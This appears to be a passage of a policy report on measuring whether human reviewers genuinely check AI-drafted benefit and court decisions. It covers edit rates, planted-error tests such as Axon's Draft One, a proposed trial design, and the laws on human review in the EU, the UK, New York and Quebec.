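Williams reduces good reliance on a tool to two rates: how often people accept its correct output and how often they catch its incorrect output. An agency can't calculate either rate without knowing which drafts were wrong, so it will be tempted to use a measure that is easier to collect.

The easiest measure to collect is the share of drafts that reviewers edit. An edit shows that someone opened the document, but not that they checked it. In Harris County, 16 judges' findings differed only cosmetically from the prosecutors' drafts, and all 16 would count as edited.

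Text similarity tries to capture how much the reviewer changed. One simple version counts the words that the reviewer inserted, deleted or replaced:

similarity = 1 − (words changed ÷ words in the draft)

Suppose a 500-word draft grants benefits from March, and a referee changes "March" to "May". The similarity is 99.8 percent, but the claimant loses two months of benefits. Another referee rewrites 200 words of a 500-word denial in a kinder tone, which lowers the similarity to 60 percent but leaves the decision unchanged. By this formula, the second edit is 200 times larger than the first.

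Changes to a draft's outcome are the closest equivalent to overrides of a score. As with overrides, the number of changes doesn't show which ones were right.

Review time is most useful as evidence when it is very short. A 1,500-word ruling takes about six minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a referee who signs 40 seconds after opening it has almost certainly not read it, unless they saw a copy elsewhere. A long time proves little, because the reviewer may have left the draft open while doing something else. Software could also log which documents the reviewer opened, since a caseworker who never opened the transcript can't have compared the draft with it.

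In a planted-error test, the agency puts known errors into some drafts and counts how many the reviewers catch. This measures the catch rate directly, but only for the kinds of error it planted. Reviewers may also read more carefully if they know about the test.

The most expensive check is to have a second official decide the same case without seeing the draft. This official reads the whole record, so they may find a witness the draft left out, even if nobody planted that omission as a test. But officials also disagree in close cases when neither has a draft, and the agency needs to know how often. Suppose two officials working without drafts agree 85 percent of the time, but signed drafts match the second official's decision only 75 percent of the time. The drafts have probably changed some outcomes, though someone still has to work out whether those changes were improvements.

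### An example with 200 drafts

In this invented example, an office reviews 200 drafts, and 20 of them have a planted wrong outcome. The reviewers edit 150 drafts. They change the outcome in 12, including nine of the 20 with planted errors.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edit rate | 150 of 200 | 75% |
| Outcome-change rate | 12 of 200 | 6% |
| Catch rate | 9 of 20 | 45% |

Reporting the first figure would make the office sound thorough, but its reviewers missed more than half of the wrong outcomes. If the other 180 drafts were right, the three remaining changes were mistaken overrides, and review reduced the number of wrong decisions from 20 to 14.

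An edit may not mean that the reviewer noticed a problem. The reviewers edited 138 of the 188 drafts whose outcome they did not change. If they edited right and wrong drafts equally often, they reworded about eight of the 11 wrong drafts and then signed them.

An office's edit rate and outcome-change rate are also very weak evidence of how many planted errors it caught. With the same two rates, it could have caught anywhere from none to 12.

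With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 66 percent. Even 100 planted errors would leave a range of about 36 to 55 percent. An agency could use a test like this to judge an office over a year, but not to rank individual referees.

### Flying squirrels in police reports

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, already sells software that can plant errors in AI drafts. The software, Draft One, writes a police report from the audio of an officer's camera, and the officer reviews the text before submitting it. The officer was at the scene, much as a referee was at the hearing, though a police report is not a ruling.

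Every draft contains blanks that the officer has to fill in. A police department can also set the tool to insert silly sentences at random. The civil liberties group ACLU (2024) gives the example of a flying squirrel entering the scene. In *Reporting Live*, an interview about the product, Axon describes these sentences as obvious errors that the officer must remove before submitting the report.

The feature is optional, and Axon's *Draft One User Guide* leaves the safeguard settings to each department's administrators. Administrators don't seem keen on the feature. According to the ACLU, Axon's chief executive conceded that the company was generally getting "not-great feedback" on it.

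Axon does not appear to have published how often officers miss the planted sentences, or whether officers who get them find more real mistakes. Outsiders can't easily work this out either. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that Draft One saves neither the original draft nor the edited versions. The officer copies the text into the police report, and the draft disappears when the window closes. EFF points out that this leaves no way to tell whether officers edit the drafts properly or how often they correct errors. An agency would have to keep the drafts to calculate any of the measures based on edits.

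A flying squirrel is also a weak test. An officer who misses it can't have read the report, but skimming could be enough to spot and remove it, without comparing anything with the video. A plausible error, such as the wrong person throwing the first punch, would better test whether the officer made that comparison, but it would be dangerous if it reached a courtroom.

Airport security avoids this problem with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then shows the screener which images it added. A drafting tool could similarly hold each ruling briefly after the referee signs it, reveal any planted error, and restore the correct text before anyone sends it out.

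Where caseworkers decide from paper files, the agency could slip old cases into the queue instead, so no live claim is at risk. This wouldn't work in Nevada, because a referee would notice a case they had never heard.

Planted errors should also be rare. If the tool is normally wrong in one draft in 50, reviewers who meet a planted error in every tenth draft will become more suspicious than they are in ordinary work. But with one planted error in every 50 drafts, the agency has to review 1,000 drafts to get 20 results. If managers punish reviewers for missing planted errors, reviewers may start to overturn good drafts, so the agency should also count mistaken overrides.

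### A trial that compares formats

Planted errors can show how well an office reviews drafts, but not whether it would have done better with scores. To test that, researchers could expand the comparison of scores and drafts outlined earlier to cover four formats. They would give reviewers the same cases, with the same errors, and randomly assign each case to come with no aid, a risk score, a bare recommendation or a full draft. No published study seems to have compared all four on complete benefit decisions.

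In Dana's appeal, "the same error" would be the tool overlooking the deputy who sent her home. One reviewer would then see a score rating misconduct as very likely, another would see only the word "deny", and a third would see the six findings and the rejection of her appeal. A fourth, with no aid, would have only the record. The comparison needs this unaided group because some people would miss the deputy even without the tool.

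Every reviewer would have to produce a decision ready to send, so the groups given a score or a recommendation would write their own decisions. Otherwise the trial would leave out the extra work of rejecting a draft. For a system like Nevada's, reviewers should also watch a recording of the hearing first. Without the recording, the results would apply mainly to caseworkers who see only the file.

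If every case gets 30 minutes, reviewers with a draft have far more time to check, since they have little to write. But an agency that buys a drafting tool usually wants to use the time saved on other cases. Half of the drafts could therefore come with the full 30 minutes and half with the shorter limit the agency plans to allow. If reviewers do badly only under the shorter limit, the text itself is probably not the problem.

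These invented figures show the share of faulty cases that reviewers would decide correctly if each view were right. In all four rows, people with no aid decide 70 percent of the same cases correctly.

| View | Score | Recommendation | Full draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from scores carries over | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| Drafts are harder to review | 50% | 45% | 25% |
| Drafts are easier to review | 50% | 45% | 65% |
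| The workplace matters more | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the workplace view is right, a tighter limit would lower all three figures by about the same amount. The recommendation group separates two effects. The difference between a score and a recommendation comes from naming an outcome, as in Kentucky's bail courts. The difference between a recommendation and a draft comes from the prose and from having a finished document to sign.

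The trial would not have to be very large. To detect a fall in the catch rate from 45 to 30 percent, researchers would need roughly 160 faulty cases in each format. Forty reviewers could supply them if each handled 40 cases in each format, four of them faulty. At half an hour per case, each reviewer would work 40 hours. The trial should include somewhat more than 160 faulty cases per format, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

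Judges and officials may be willing to take part in trials. In the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), 22 judges, about 11 percent of the court, volunteered and were divided into three groups with staggered phases. They used AI to revise and translate text and to find legal provisions. The court did not authorize using the tools to draft judgments, so the pilot can't show how well judges review AI-drafted ones.

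### What the law requires of a reviewer

Many laws and court policies require human review, but the main ones in Europe, New York and Quebec do not require anyone to measure what share of errors reviewers catch.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include cases where a law authorizes the decision and protects the person's rights. An agency can also avoid the restriction by having an official decide, which makes the quality of the official's review a legal question. In 2018 guidelines, European data protection authorities wrote that a token review is not enough, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

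In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a credit score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the evidence included what amounts to a very low override rate.

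The same reasoning might apply to a drafting tool if officials sign nearly everything it produces. But they may also do so because the drafts are nearly always right. To tell whether officials are reviewing the drafts, a court would need something like a catch rate, the share of wrong drafts that officials catch.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits and tools that help judges interpret facts and law. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Because the requirement concerns what reviewers are able to do, the tool's maker would not necessarily be in breach if a referee could reverse any draft but never read one.

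These obligations do not apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for such systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the same new date.

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, or using software to evaluate things about a person, such as their reliability or finances. A fraud score is clearly profiling, but a drafted ruling about why someone left a job may or may not be, so the test covers both formats but could work differently for each. If a decision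 counts as solely automated, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. The rules are stricter when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

#### New York

The New York courts' interim AI policy, which has bound judges and staff since October 2025, requires anyone who uses generative AI to review its output thoroughly. The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) gives judges more detailed advice. They may use approved tools to help draft or edit opinions, but must not delegate the decision or rely on an AI tool to confirm that a cited case exists.

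This works well for a judge who decides before asking for a draft, but it is harder to apply when the draft comes first. A judge who reads a persuasive ruling and agrees with it has formally made the decision, but the draft may have strongly influenced it. The committee does not tell judges to form a view before they ask for a draft, and it suggests no way to check whether they did.

#### Quebec

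Quebec's courts went further after two embarrassing cases. In March 2026 the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Superior Court ruling cited nonexistent case law. National Magazine's *Where’s the source for this?* describes the ruling as a commercial fraud judgment of more than $120 million, which the defendants are appealing. No one has confirmed that the judge used AI, but the case created urgency among judges, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026).

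The second case concerned an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whom the parties choose. A care home claimed about $1.2 million from the health authority, and the arbitrator rejected the claim because the home had missed a deadline. His award relied on three nonexistent court decisions, a nonexistent arbitration award and an article that nobody could find. The Cour supérieure du Québec annulled his award in April, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026).

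Justice Martin Sheehan could annul the award only on a short list of grounds, and he had no power to decide whether the arbitrator had got the law right. He relied on the ground that the parties had not received the procedure they agreed to, which included a decision by the person they had chosen. He concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and "abdicated" his role of reviewing the result. Sheehan also quoted an earlier appeal ruling on how people often discover that a first impression is wrong when they try to give reasons for it, which is the same idea as the opinion that "won't write".

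He did not ban AI drafting. The law firm BLG (2026) sums up the principle as "assistance is permitted, but delegation is prohibited". Another award might survive if the arbitrator had used AI only a little, or if the false references concerned a minor point.

The proof came entirely from invented citations, which are the easiest errors to find. If the AI had cited real cases but left out the care home's best argument, the other side would have had no reason to complain, and the care home would have struggled to show that nobody had reviewed the draft. Lee (2026) makes a related point about judges in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against You?* The new guidelines don't require judges to disclose that they used AI, so a citation that doesn't check out may be a litigant's only clue that they did.

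The Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, which four levels of court signed on 31 August, tell judges not to use generative AI to determine an outcome, assess credibility or write the reasons for a decision. The wording is strict, but the courts' announcement, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), calls the guidelines recommendations. Judges are therefore expected to respect the bar, but there is no stated penalty for breaking it.

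Judges may still use AI to correct or translate their own writing, though not draft judgments. They may also ask for a strictly descriptive summary of testimony, as long as they check it against the source and the tool does not decide what is relevant. That last condition may be hard to meet, because any summary of Dana's hearing has to leave something out. A tool that leaves out the deputy has in effect decided what is relevant, whatever the judge asked for.

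#### Which rules treat drafts differently

| Rule | What it requires | Does it separate scores from drafts? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Real human involvement, or an exception that applies | No |
| EU AI Act Article 14, from December 2027 | People able to understand and reverse the output | No |
| UK test | Meaningful human involvement, taking account of profiling | Not directly |
| New York courts | The judge decides, and reviews any AI text | Partly, by separating drafting from deciding |
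| Quebec courts | The judge decides and writes the reasons | Yes, by ruling out AI-written reasons |

Only Quebec's guidelines treat writing the reasons as part of judging. They cover only generative AI, so they exclude ordinary statistical risk scores. Neither Quebec's guidelines nor New York's policy would apply to a benefits agency, where officials who are not judges make most routine decisions.

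An agency could still borrow an idea from the optional checklist attached to Quebec's guidelines, which covers whether the judge formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. A referee could enter a provisional outcome before the software opens the draft, much as Dominguez Braswell proposed for judges. Entering it would take a few seconds. The agency could then count how often referees switch to the draft's outcome and, by planting errors in drafts, how often they switch from a right answer to a wrong one.
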